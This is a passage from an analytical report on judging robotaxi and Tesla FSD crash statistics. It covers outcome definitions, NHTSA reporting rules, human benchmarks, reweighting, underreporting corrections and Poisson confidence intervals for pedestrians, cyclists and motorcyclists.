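These are substantial reductions, between 40% and 69% for major collisions, and every interval lies well below 1. Comparing road types separately also answers much of the objection that people mostly use FSD on highways. Tesla says it spent several months validating the data with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. This partly answers Koopman's earlier complaint that nobody outside the company could check its figures.

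The comparison still has weaknesses, and Tesla lists the main ones itself. The figures don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If a driver turns FSD off on a crowded street, those harder miles count as manual driving. Tesla therefore describes the results as associations, not causal estimates. The FSD figures also cover only cars with Hardware 4, a recent version of Tesla's computer, while the manual group appears to include older cars.

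FSD's advantage is also much smaller when the comparison is with manually driven Teslas rather than the national average. Koopman calculated from Tesla's November 2025 highway figures that cars on FSD went 5.9 times as far between major collisions as the average US vehicle, but only 1.8 times as far as manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The highway ratio of 0.55 in the table is the inverse of that 1.8.

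Neither comparison shows how FSD affects people outside the car. The table is based on 382 major collisions over 1.9 billion miles. At average US rates, traffic covering that distance would kill about four pedestrians, two motorcyclists in crashes with other vehicles, and perhaps one cyclist. The expected number for FSD should be lower because a large share of its miles are on highways. If FSD doubled those deaths, the ratios in the table would barely change, partly because the deaths would be few compared with the 382 collisions and partly because few of them would trigger an airbag.

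Critics can also mismatch outcome measures to Tesla's disadvantage. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, counted 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles by Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles, and compared this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for human drivers. But the 14 came from reports under NHTSA's order, which include very light contacts, so the comparison sets nearly all robotaxi contacts against moderate ones by human drivers. In two of the five newest crashes, a robotaxi backed into a fixed object at 1 or 2 mph, and neither could have reached the 5 mph change in speed that defines a minor collision.

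### What the European dashboard shows about vulnerable road users

None of the dashboard's eight studies separates collisions by type of road user. heise online's *Tesla FSD* reported that the Netherlands, Lithuania and Estonia had approved FSD by late May 2026. Under European law, new systems are assessed for equivalent safety, which is a question about safety thresholds.

The closest evidence on pedestrians and cyclists comes from test drives on fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. Trained safety drivers supervised the drives, and Tesla counted each crosswalk, roundabout or similar feature as a pass unless the driver had to intervene.

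| Encounter | Tests | Interventions | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 47,474 | 161 | 99.66% |
| Yielding at a bike lane | 7,108 | 10 | 99.86% |
| Yielding at a sidewalk | 4,202 | 5 | 99.88% |

Tesla recorded no safety-critical event in any of these tests. An intervention doesn't mean that the car would have hit anyone, since the driver may have stepped in to prevent a traffic violation. Still, over the 611 runs on the six routes, drivers intervened at a crosswalk about once every four runs. The pass rates describe the software together with a trained supervisor, and Tesla gives no figure for human drivers on the same routes, so the pass rates can't be used to calculate a rate ratio.

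Motorcyclists have no category in these tests. They come up in the dashboard only in an explanation of why Tesla counts turn signals.

The dashboard also reports how often automatic emergency braking activated, which Tesla treats as a sign of near misses. On most European roads, the brakes intervened 70% to 97% less often per mile with FSD than with manual driving. The rates were about equal on local access roads, the quietest streets, where drivers share space with people walking and cycling. There, the brakes activated 683 times per million miles with FSD and 654 times with manual driving. The FSD rate is based on only 37 activations and has an interval of 481 to 941, so FSD could be modestly better or worse than manual driving on these roads.

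Tesla also reports no collisions caused by FSD in about a million test miles across Europe. At the dashboard's European rates, manually driven Teslas with active safety features would have had about one collision, major or minor, over that distance, so a record of zero would often occur by chance.

### Crashes without contact and parked cars

Even with a well-chosen outcome measure, a safety comparison depends on which crashes the company includes. Waymo includes a crash only if something touched its vehicle and the vehicle was in traffic. It excludes crashes without contact, even those it must report to NHTSA because its driving allegedly contributed. It also excludes crashes involving its legally parked cars, meaning those in a marked space or within 18 inches of the curb.

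Waymo excludes crashes in which its car was untouched or parked, to be consistent with the police data behind its human benchmark. Those data don't include vehicles that nothing touched, and parked cars count as fixed objects. Counting such crashes for Waymo alone would make its cars look worse than human drivers for the same behaviour.

Applying the same exclusion to robotaxis and human drivers is fair only if the excluded crashes are about equally common for both. Suppose a robotaxi stops abruptly in its lane, and a motorcyclist swerves around it and hits an oncoming car. Waymo's comparison leaves out this crash because nothing touched the robotaxi. If robotaxis make unexpected stops more often than human drivers do, the exclusion would hide a real difference. The extra stops would harm riders more than people in cars, because a rider who swerves or brakes hard can fall.

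The rule on parked cars raises a similar problem when passengers get out. Suppose a robotaxi pulls over and a passenger opens the door into the path of a cyclist, who hits it and breaks a collarbone.

Under the reporting order, this is a crash because the cyclist hit part of the vehicle and was injured. Waymo should report it if the driving system was on within the previous 30 seconds, as it normally would be at a drop-off. The airbag and tow-away counts won't include it, but the injury count may, depending on where the car stopped.

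- If the car stopped in a traffic lane or across a bike lane, it was still in traffic. The crash should appear in the cyclist row of Waymo's injury table.
- If it stopped legally at the curb and shifted into park, a literal reading of Waymo's rule leaves the crash out. Waymo's own example of the rule is a car waiting for its next customer, so a drop-off may be a borderline case.
- If the cyclist swerved around the door without touching it and another vehicle hit them, the crash stays out wherever the robotaxi stopped.

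The cyclist's injury could be identical in all three cases. The human benchmark also excludes door strikes by ordinary parked cars, but a robotaxi lets passengers out many times a day and a private car only a few. Door strikes are therefore probably more common per mile for robotaxis, and excluding them from both counts would favour Waymo. A fairer comparison might use taxis and ride-hailing cars, but Waymo says no public data give their crash rates and mileage.

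Readers can check how Waymo treated a particular crash. Its data hub has a downloadable list of the crashes in its analysis, with each crash's NHTSA report number, day, location and outcome groups. Someone who knows when and where a cyclist was hurt can find the report in NHTSA's public data and search for its number in Waymo's list. If the number isn't there, or the list doesn't place the crash in the injury group, one of Waymo's inclusion rules has probably excluded it.

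### Changes to the reporting order and hidden narratives

The counts also depend on what the government requires companies to report, which changed on 16 June 2025, when NHTSA's third amendment to the order took effect.

| | Before | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance crashes that companies must report | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, tow-away, or any crash that involved a vulnerable road user | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a vulnerable road user struck |
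| Serious driverless crashes | The same events | The same events, but with a vulnerable road user "struck" instead of "involved" |
| Deadline | One day for deaths, hospital treatment and vulnerable road users, with an update within ten days; five days for other airbag and tow-away crashes | Five days |

NHTSA says it wanted to streamline reporting and focus on the reports that had been most useful in its safety reviews. For driver assistance, the main crashes that no longer have to be reported are those in which a vehicle needed towing but none of the other conditions applied. Most of these probably involved only vehicles, so the change will raise the share of reports that concern vulnerable road users even if the systems behave as before. If a company used to file 100 reports, of which 10 involved vulnerable road users and 30 were tow-aways only, it would now file 70, and the share involving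 vulnerable road users would rise from 10% to 14%.

The change from "involved" to "struck" may matter to motorcyclists in particular. A rider who runs into the side of a turning car is involved in a crash, but whether the car struck the rider is open to debate. The company must still report the crash if the rider goes to hospital.

In 2026 NHTSA sought renewed approval from the White House budget office to collect the data. It asked for an extension in March and a three-year reinstatement in May, both on the streamlined terms. It received fourteen comments on the March notice, including one from Consumer Reports (2026).

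In a June letter, Senators Markey and Blumenthal ask NHTSA to expand the order to require reporting of mileage, fleet size, road type and the data behind any public safety claim. They also want reports of incidents without a crash, including dangerous encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. According to the senators, NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning system for defects, not as a basis for comparing companies.

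According to Koopman and the senators, Tesla is the only company that routinely withholds its written accounts of crashes as confidential business information. From the remaining fields, Gioino could still report what the Austin robotaxis hit and at what speed, but not why. Companies can also amend their reports. Tesla first classed a July 2025 robotaxi crash as property damage only and later amended the report to say that someone had gone to hospital, so data downloaded before the amendment missed an injury.

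### A checklist for crash counts

1. Find the exact definition of the event. If it depends on an airbag or a tow truck, treat the result as evidence about people in vehicles.
2. Check that the human benchmark uses the same event. If it doesn't, ask whether the mismatch helps or hurts the system.
3. Look for separate rows for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. "Vulnerable road users" may or may not include motorcyclists.
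4. Find out whose injuries count: everyone's, or only those of the vehicle's occupants.
5. For driver assistance, find the time window after the system switches off, and compare it with the 30 seconds in NHTSA's order.
6. Ask how the company learns of a crash, and what happens when the car sends no data.
7. Read the exclusions. Look for crashes without contact, parked cars, and phrases such as "due to the system's performance", which filter crashes by cause.
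8. If the figures span 16 June 2025, check whether the reporting rules changed the count.
9. Take a crash in which you know a cyclist, pedestrian or rider was hurt, and see whether it appears in the company's figures.

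## Choosing the human benchmark and the miles

Human crash rates vary so much from place to place that the choice of benchmark can matter as much as the quality of the driving. On roads other than freeways, drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). A fair comparison therefore has to do more than divide crashes by miles, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues about studies of driverless vehicles.

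In January 2024 researchers from Waymo, IIHS, insurers, universities and the robotaxi company Cruise met in Washington to discuss how to make these comparisons. *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fifteen recommendations that followed. The most important is that crashes and miles should be compatible between the automated system and the human benchmark. Where researchers can't remove a bias, they should make the assumption that understates the automated system's safety. The checklist also warns against inferring results for severe crashes from results for minor ones. None of its fifteen headings mentions types of road user, so a study could follow all of them and still publish a single ratio pooled across road users.

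### Place, road type, vehicle age and time of day

Waymo calculates that a national average overstates the risk of a fatal crash threefold in Boston and understates it threefold in Memphis. A robotaxi that drove exactly like the average Boston driver would therefore seem to have 67% fewer fatal crashes than the average American driver.

Road type also matters, because the fatal crash rate across the 50 largest US urban areas is 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. Waymo has driven few driverless miles on freeways, so its benchmark excludes human drivers' freeway crashes and freeway miles. Excluding only the crashes would make human drivers look safer than they are. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues) provides separate freeway benchmarks for later use.

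Waymo's main benchmark covers passenger vehicles of all ages, although newer cars crash less, judging by insurance claims. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims that other people made against Waymo with claims against human drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. These figures imply that the newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer bodily-injury claims than all human-driven cars.

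Insurance claims are a useful second benchmark because they include crashes that never reached the police. The first Swiss Re study, over 3.8 million miles, grouped human drivers' claims by the policyholder's zip code and weighted each zip code by Waymo's miles there. It did not correct for road type, as *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) points out, so its human benchmark mixes freeway and surface-street driving. A liability claim also depends on someone blaming the driver. If a motorcyclist falls while avoiding a robotaxi and never files a claim, the crash is missing from these data, even if the rider is badly hurt.

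Until recently, researchers could not match human benchmarks to the time of day because they lacked hourly mileage for human drivers. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues combined police data from four counties with hourly traffic volumes. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human drivers crashed at 2.0 to 4.8 times their average rate on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends. Those hours account for 1.5% of human miles and about four times that share of Waymo's. Human drivers who divided their miles between places and hours as Waymo does would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as human drivers overall.

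Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than that benchmark over 127 million miles (95% interval 77% to 88%). By this estimate, it avoided 359 injury crashes, 189 of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

### The average driver or a careful one

Drunk and tired drivers are one reason for the high crash rate at night, so matching the time of day puts more of them in the benchmark. That is appropriate for estimating how many crashes a city avoids when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic. It is less useful to a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi whose driver is probably sober, or to a regulator who wants to know whether the software drives as well as a careful person. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* attributes much of the dispute over robotaxi safety to companies, critics and regulators using different benchmarks.

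Waymo uses the average driver as its benchmark in its published results. It says that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive driving because nobody knows how many miles people drive that way. In simulations it uses a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the hazard. Ride-hailing drivers are another possible reference group. University of Michigan researchers have built a San Francisco benchmark from the insurance and tracking records of rental cars used mainly for ride-hailing, but those records are private, so the results are hard to check.

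The effect of a stricter standard can be calculated from how much it lowers the human crash rate. If excluding impaired and distracted drivers lowered the human injury crash rate by a quarter, Waymo's overall rate ratio would rise from 0.18 to 0.24, or 76% fewer crashes. Careful drivers would have to crash 82% less often than average drivers to match Waymo.

### Correcting for unreported crashes

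NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, while a robotaxi company must report every injury crash it knows about. Waymo therefore raises the human rate. If police reports show 2.0 injury crashes per million miles, those are the 68% that people reported, and the full rate is

2.0 / (1 − 0.32) = 2.94 per million miles

The correction raises the benchmark by 47%, not 32%. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 82% below the corrected benchmark of 3.77, and it would still be 74% below the uncorrected benchmark of about 2.56.

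Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary between cities, so a national figure may be wrong for any one of them. Underreporting may also vary between types of road user. If half of all cyclist injury crashes went unreported, the right multiplier for cyclists would be 2.0, and using the standard 1.47 would make human drivers look safer around cyclists than they are. The estimate is even less certain for crashes with only property damage. Waymo gives the unreported share as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, which correspond to multipliers of 2.5 and 3.3.

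### Reweighting a city to the streets driven

Robotaxis go where passengers want to go, which is mostly the busier parts of a city. Chen and colleagues, all at Waymo, developed the method that Waymo uses to adjust for this:

1. Divide the map into cells, which average 1.27 square kilometres.
2. In each cell, divide human drivers' crashes by the miles they drove there.
3. Multiply each cell's human crash rate by the robotaxis' miles in that cell.
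4. Add up the results and divide by the robotaxis' total miles.

The answer is the crash rate that human drivers would have if they divided their miles between the cells as the robotaxis do. Here is an invented city with only two cells:

| Area | Human miles | Human injury crashes | Human rate per million miles | Robotaxi miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 20 million | 120 | 6.0 | 7 million |
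| Suburbs | 80 million | 160 | 2.0 | 3 million |
| Whole city | 100 million | 280 | 2.8 | 10 million |

reweighted benchmark = (7 × 6.0 + 3 × 2.0) / 10 = 4.8 per million miles

If the robotaxis had 12 injury crashes in their 10 million miles, their rate would be 1.2 per million miles, which is 0.43 times the city average and 0.25 times the reweighted benchmark.

Chen and colleagues reweighted the human injury crash rate to match 21.9 million driverless miles driven up to June 2024. This raised the human rate by 38% in San Francisco, 34% in Los Angeles and 19% in Phoenix. In San Francisco, adjusting for time of day alone raised it by only 5%. The size of the adjustment changes as a service grows. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with fewer crashes than average, and reweighting to match those miles lowered the human rate. A benchmark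 should therefore be weighted by the same miles over which the driverless crashes were counted.

Reweighting can't remove differences within a cell. A square kilometre can contain both a six-lane road and a quiet side street, and cells can't be made much smaller because the public mileage data leave out local roads. For a group rate ratio, the second step should also use only crashes that hurt that group, because a cell with many car crashes doesn't necessarily have many motorcycle crashes. Many cells will have no motorcycle crashes in a given year, so the group's benchmark will be less precise. Waymo publishes the miles and crash counts for each cell, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

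### Counting crashes or crashed vehicles

A benchmark built from national statistics should count the human-driven vehicles in crashes, not the crashes themselves, because a robotaxi company counts its own vehicles' crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100 miles.

In 2022 the US had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. An automated fleet's crash rate counts crashed vehicles, so using 1.9 as the benchmark would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look about 1.8 times worse than them. The error mostly affects collisions between vehicles, because a crash in which one car hits one pedestrian counts once either way.

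### Two benchmarks for the same cities

In July 2026, IIHS published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which dealt with unreported crashes by adjusting the robotaxi crash count. The researchers started with 977 separate crashes from the Standing General Order and removed those on private property, those with a human driving and those that weren't really crashes. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company's name on the side of the car. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the rest.

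They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, or 22%. These judgements can be checked against police involvement, which the reports mentioned in 16% of the "no" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases. Of the 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes per mile was 68% lower than human drivers' rate of police-reported crashes.

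For injury crashes, the two benchmarks give very different human rates and nearly the same overall reduction.

| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Human drivers compared | Passenger vehicles in the counties served, reweighted to Waymo's streets | All vehicles in the whole urbanized area |
| Unreported crashes | Raises the human injury rate | Removes minor Waymo crashes |
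| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |
| San Francisco: human rate | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| San Francisco: Waymo rate | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| San Francisco: reduction | 90% | 76% |

Most of the San Francisco gap can be explained. Removing the underreporting correction lowers Waymo's figure of 6.71 to about 4.6, and also removing the reweighting lowers it to about 3.3. The remaining factor of 2.6 probably comes mainly from geography, because the IIHS benchmark includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo operated mostly in the dense city. Weak data may add to the gap. California crash records often lacked coordinates, so the IIHS researchers had to place crashes by city name, and the federal mileage estimate for the region rose 29% in 2024.

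San Francisco also raises Waymo's overall benchmark of 3.77, because it is an average of the city rates, weighted by Waymo's miles. The San Francisco area has 30% of those miles and more than half of the injury crashes the benchmark predicts. The IIHS average of 1.49 is weighted by human miles, only 12% of which are in the San Francisco region.

The overall reductions agree because the human and Waymo crash rates are both lower in the IIHS study, by similar proportions. Its human rate is 60% below the one Waymo uses because it isn't corrected for underreporting and covers quieter areas. Its Waymo rate is 58% below the company's own figure, partly because the researchers excluded crashes such as those in which someone complained of pain and then left.

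The two results match so closely partly by luck, since they rank the cities differently. San Francisco has the largest injury reduction of the three main cities in Waymo's data but the smallest in the IIHS data, where the reductions are 81% in Phoenix and 77% in Los Angeles. The IIHS figures for individual cities are based on very few crashes, five with injuries in San Francisco and two in Los Angeles.

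The IIHS total changes fairly little under other reasonable choices. In seven of the 64 crashes, injuries were of unknown severity or not recorded clearly enough to classify. Counting all crashes of unknown severity as injury crashes, for both Waymo and human drivers, gives a reduction of 75%. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each city gives 79%. The study uses a method independent of Waymo but relies on the company's mileage and written crash accounts.

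### Miles driven and people met

Car miles are a reasonable measure of a car's opportunities to hit another car. They are a poor measure of its opportunities to hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, because the numbers of these road users vary so much by street, hour and season. A group's injury rate is really the product of two things:

injuries per mile = encounters per mile × injuries per encounter

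Suppose human drivers in a metropolitan area pass 2 pedestrians per mile and injure 0.3 per million miles, while a downtown robotaxi fleet passes 10 per mile and also injures 0.3 per million miles. The rate ratio per mile is 1.0, but the fleet injures one-fifth as many pedestrians per encounter. A per-mile ratio can also make a fleet look safer than it is. If a fleet meets a quarter as many motorcycles per mile as human drivers do and has a motorcyclist rate ratio of 0.5, it is twice as dangerous as human drivers per encounter.

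The rate per mile measures how much harm the fleet does to a group for the distance it drives. The rate per encounter measures how well the system handles that group, so it is more useful for predicting what will happen when the service moves to streets with more riders.

Reweighting to small cells helps because it compares robotaxis with people driving through the same neighbourhoods. The IIHS benchmark isn't reweighted this way, and its large urbanized areas include suburbs where few people walk, so it probably understates how often human drivers would hit pedestrians on Waymo's streets.

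Better data would include hourly counts of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles on each street. Robotaxis already detect the road users around them, so operators could publish the number of encounters per mile for each group and cell. Multiplying those rates by the miles people drive in the same cells and hours would give the approximate number of encounters for human drivers. As a more basic step, Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring every operator to report miles by month and location, separating driverless from supervised driving.

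### Cars with nobody aboard

A human-driven car always contains at least one person who can be hurt, but a robotaxi drives empty between passengers. Nobody was aboard in 31 (48%) of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study. Of those, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with passengers.

Jang found a similar pattern among driverless vehicles generally, 52% of which were empty when they crashed. Among crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, someone was hurt in 14% of those with an empty driverless vehicle and 44% of those with passengers on board, compared with 66% of comparable crashes of human-driven vehicles. Empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the difference in injury share between driverless and human-driven crashes. This estimate is rough because driverless vehicles may travel on different routes, at different speeds and at different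 times when they carry passengers.

The IIHS data allow a similar estimate for the crash rate. If the empty Waymo cars had been in injury crashes as often as the occupied ones, 14 of their 31 crashes would have caused an injury (or one of unknown severity) instead of 6. The reduction would fall from 75% to about 66%, so empty seats explain some of Waymo's advantage, but not most of it. Waymo also points out that its cars' airbags deploy even when the cars are empty, and that it has a similar reduction in airbag crashes.

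Part of the overall reduction comes from robotaxis sometimes having no one inside who could be hurt. An empty robotaxi injures a pedestrian as badly as a full one, so this is another reason not to apply the overall reduction to pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists.

### When a company publishes no mileage

Outsiders can't calculate how often a company's vehicles crash without knowing their mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. They can still compare the mix of crashes with that of human drivers, as Jang did. Jang found that turns across another vehicle's path accounted for a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The share of single-vehicle crashes was also smaller, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share.

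Jang also used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which assumes that vehicles are struck in rear-end crashes roughly in proportion to how much they drive. The number of times a fleet is struck can then be used in place of its miles. Among human drivers, the ratio of striking to struck vehicles is 1. For driverless vehicles it was 0.12, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23. The IIHS data show a similar ratio for Waymo, with 2 striking and 13 struck in two-vehicle crashes.

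The method fails if the fleet's driving causes others to hit it. A robotaxi that brakes abruptly will be struck more often, which makes its ratio look better even though the braking endangers motorcyclists following behind.

Jang's study also shows how easily the federal data can mislead. Three examples affect anyone who downloads them:

- Waymo enters "None" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered "Remote". Selecting only "None" for 2021 to 2024 returns 456 crashes, of which 455 are Waymo's.
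- Operators often tow a vehicle because it can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle was towed, and in 159 the other vehicle was. If any tow makes a crash count as serious, backing crashes look 10.3 times as common among driverless vehicles as among human drivers. If only a tow of the other vehicle counts, they disappear.
- Companies write the accounts. In 26 crashes where the recorded contact points showed the automated vehicle striking the other, the language model that read the accounts agreed in only 7. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end comparison.

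The crash types are of little help in measuring safety for people outside the car, because Jang's coding puts pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and animals in one category and has no category for motorcyclists. Sorting the same reports by who was hit would give each group's share of the crashes, but not its rate ratio.

### The case that the evidence is still insufficient

In January, Zipper (2026), a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, argued in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that researchers can't yet tell whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. Zipper based this on interviews with independent researchers, and several of their objections concern the benchmark.

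Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's transportation technology centre, said he had seen no unbiased and transparent analysis, because companies control what they release. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data. The IIHS study, which appeared six months later, partly answers his objection, but only for Waymo.

Liu also objected that Waymo drives mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Both benchmarks exclude freeways, but neither matches speed limits directly. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Reweighting by cell reduces this mismatch but doesn't remove it. Liu also suggested that robotaxi passengers may not wear their seat belts. In the IIHS study, everyone was belted in 28 of the 33 Waymo crashes with people aboard.

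The objection about deaths is stronger. Waymo had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though it was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, noted that this is a higher rate than the US average of about one death per 80 million miles. That comparison counts vehicles in fatal crashes for Waymo but deaths for all traffic. Many fatal crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the average driver is in a fatal crash more often than once per 80 million miles. But two crashes are too few to settle the question, even with matching units. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison of deaths needs about 2 billion miles.

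Zipper's conclusion is therefore too strong for Waymo's injury crashes, where comparisons with two different benchmarks agree in direction, but it holds for deaths and for companies that publish no mileage.

Zipper also argues that a lower crash rate may not mean fewer crashes, because robotaxis could increase driving. If they were 20% safer per mile and total driving rose by 30%, crashes would rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). But a system with a rate ratio of 0.18 would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before crashes increased. That holds only for miles that replace human driving. When a robotaxi trip replaces a subway ride or a walk, it prevents no crashes by human drivers, so any pedestrian or rider it injures is an additional casualty.

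## Calculating risk for each type of road user, with its uncertainty

A group's rate ratio is the number of crashes that injured its members divided by the number human drivers would be expected to have over the same miles. Waymo publishes both numbers for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Its cars had 8 injury crashes with motorcyclists in 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, compared with 43 expected for human drivers, so the motorcyclist rate ratio is 8 / 43, or 0.19.

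The fleet had only 8 such crashes, and another with the same underlying risk could easily have had 5 or 12, so the ratio needs a confidence interval.

### The exact Poisson interval

Crashes are rare and mostly independent of one another, so the number a fleet has over a given distance roughly follows a Poisson distribution. If the long-run average for that distance is μ, the probability of exactly *k* crashes is

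μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

The exact method looks for the averages that would make the observed count only barely plausible. For 8 crashes:

- At an average of 3.45, a fleet would have 8 or more crashes only 2.5% of the time. This is the lower limit.
- At an average of 15.76, a fleet would have 8 or fewer crashes only 2.5% of the time. This is the upper limit.

Dividing both limits by the 43 expected crashes gives an interval of 0.08 to 0.37. In a spreadsheet, the lower limit before this division is CHISQ.INV(0.025, 2k)/2 and the upper limit is CHISQ.INV(0.975, 2k+2)/2, where k is the number of observed crashes.

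This calculation treats the benchmark as a fixed number, although it also comes from a count. Waymo uses a method, published by the statistician Wayne Nelson in 1970, that allows for chance in both counts. The two methods give nearly the same result because the human counts are so much larger. In Waymo's example of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, the interval around the reduction is almost the same whether the human data cover 100 million miles or trillions.

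The table gives the result for each group. The last two columns show each group's share of all injury crashes.

| Injury crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Rate ratio | 95% interval | Share, human drivers | Share, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.03–0.16 | 9.1% | 3.8% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 0.14 | 0.06–0.26 | 6.4% | 4.9% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 0.19 | 0.08–0.37 | 4.2% | 4.4% |
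| These three groups together | 201 | 24 | 0.12 | 0.08–0.18 | 19.6% | 13.2% |
| All other injury crashes | 822 | 158 | 0.19 | 0.16–0.22 | 80.4% | 86.8% |
| All injury crashes | 1,023 | 182 | 0.18 | 0.15–0.21 | 100% | 100% |

All three groups have far fewer injury crashes with Waymo than the benchmark predicts, and none of the intervals comes close to 1, so these data show no rise in risk for any group. Even the upper end of the motorcyclist interval, 0.37, would mean 63% fewer injury crashes.

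The three groups' combined share of injury crashes fell from about 20% to 13% because their risk fell by more than the risk in other crashes. Rear-end collisions between vehicles explain much of this difference. Waymo had 88 that caused an injury, against 169 expected, a reduction of only 48%, and these make up almost half of its remaining injury crashes.

The motorcyclists' share stayed about the same because their ratio is close to the overall ratio. They appear to benefit less than pedestrians, but the counts are too small to be sure. If the true reduction were the same for both groups, motorcyclists would account for at least 8 of the 15 crashes about 7% of the time.

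### What the interval leaves out

A Poisson interval accounts only for chance variation in the number of crashes, not for error in the benchmark or doubtful decisions about which crashes to count.

One way to test the benchmark is to calculate how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Under the benchmark, human drivers would have had 43 injury crashes with motorcyclists. The interval for motorcyclists would reach 1 only if the correct number were below 16. For cyclists, the number would have to fall from 65 to 17, and for pedestrians from 93 to 14.

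Removing Waymo's correction for unreported human crashes has a smaller effect. It lowers the expected numbers by 32%, and the ratios become 0.11 for pedestrians (0.04–0.23), 0.20 for cyclists (0.09–0.39) and 0.27 for motorcyclists (0.12–0.54).

A single borderline case can also change a ratio based on eight crashes. Waymo (2025) describes one in the notes to its data. A minibike rider fell in the next lane, and the riderless minibike tumbled into the path of a Waymo car. The collision injured nobody, so Waymo reported no injuries to NHTSA. Its analysis still counts the event as an injury crash, because the rider was hurt in the same sequence of events and police data would include it. Waymo treats the minibike as a motorcycle, so this is probably one of the eight crashes. Without it, the ratio would be 0.16.

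### How the estimates changed as the miles grew

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo made the same comparison over 56.7 million miles, dividing crashes into 11 types. Rates of injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were all significantly below the human benchmark, and no crash type was significantly above it.

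That result depended on very few motorcycle crashes. At the June 2026 benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes with motorcyclists over that distance, so an interval could lie wholly below 1 only if Waymo had about three or fewer such crashes.

The next two rows show how slowly such counts build up. Waymo reported 76 (93%) fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 48 (84%) fewer with cyclists and 32 (84%) fewer with motorcyclists through March 2026. Those figures imply the counts in the first row.

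| Data through | Pedestrians: Waymo / expected | Cyclists: Waymo / expected | Motorcyclists: Waymo / expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 6 / 82 | 9 / 57 | 6 / 38 |
| June 2026 | 7 / 93 | 9 / 65 | 8 / 43 |

The March data covered more than 220 million miles, according to Waymo (2026), so the fleet added roughly 50 million miles in three months. Over those 50 million miles, it had two more injury crashes with motorcyclists, compared with about five expected for human drivers. The reduction in injury crashes with motorcyclists fell from 84% to 82%, a change well within what chance would produce.

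The motorcyclist interval also barely changed, from 0.06–0.34 to 0.08–0.37. An interval's relative width depends on how many crashes the fleet has had, not how many miles it has driven. A fleet that seldom hits motorcyclists can soon be distinguished from human drivers, but it will take a long time to show whether it reduces these crashes by closer to 65% or 90%.

### The IIHS results for the same groups

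The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues also has separate results for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but it covers only 50 million miles and includes police-reportable crashes of any severity, not just injury crashes. The expected numbers below are calculated from the study's human crash rates.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Rate ratio | 95% interval | Interval if Waymo had had none |
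|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 203 | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 | |
| Pedestrians | 4.2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 | 0–0.88 |
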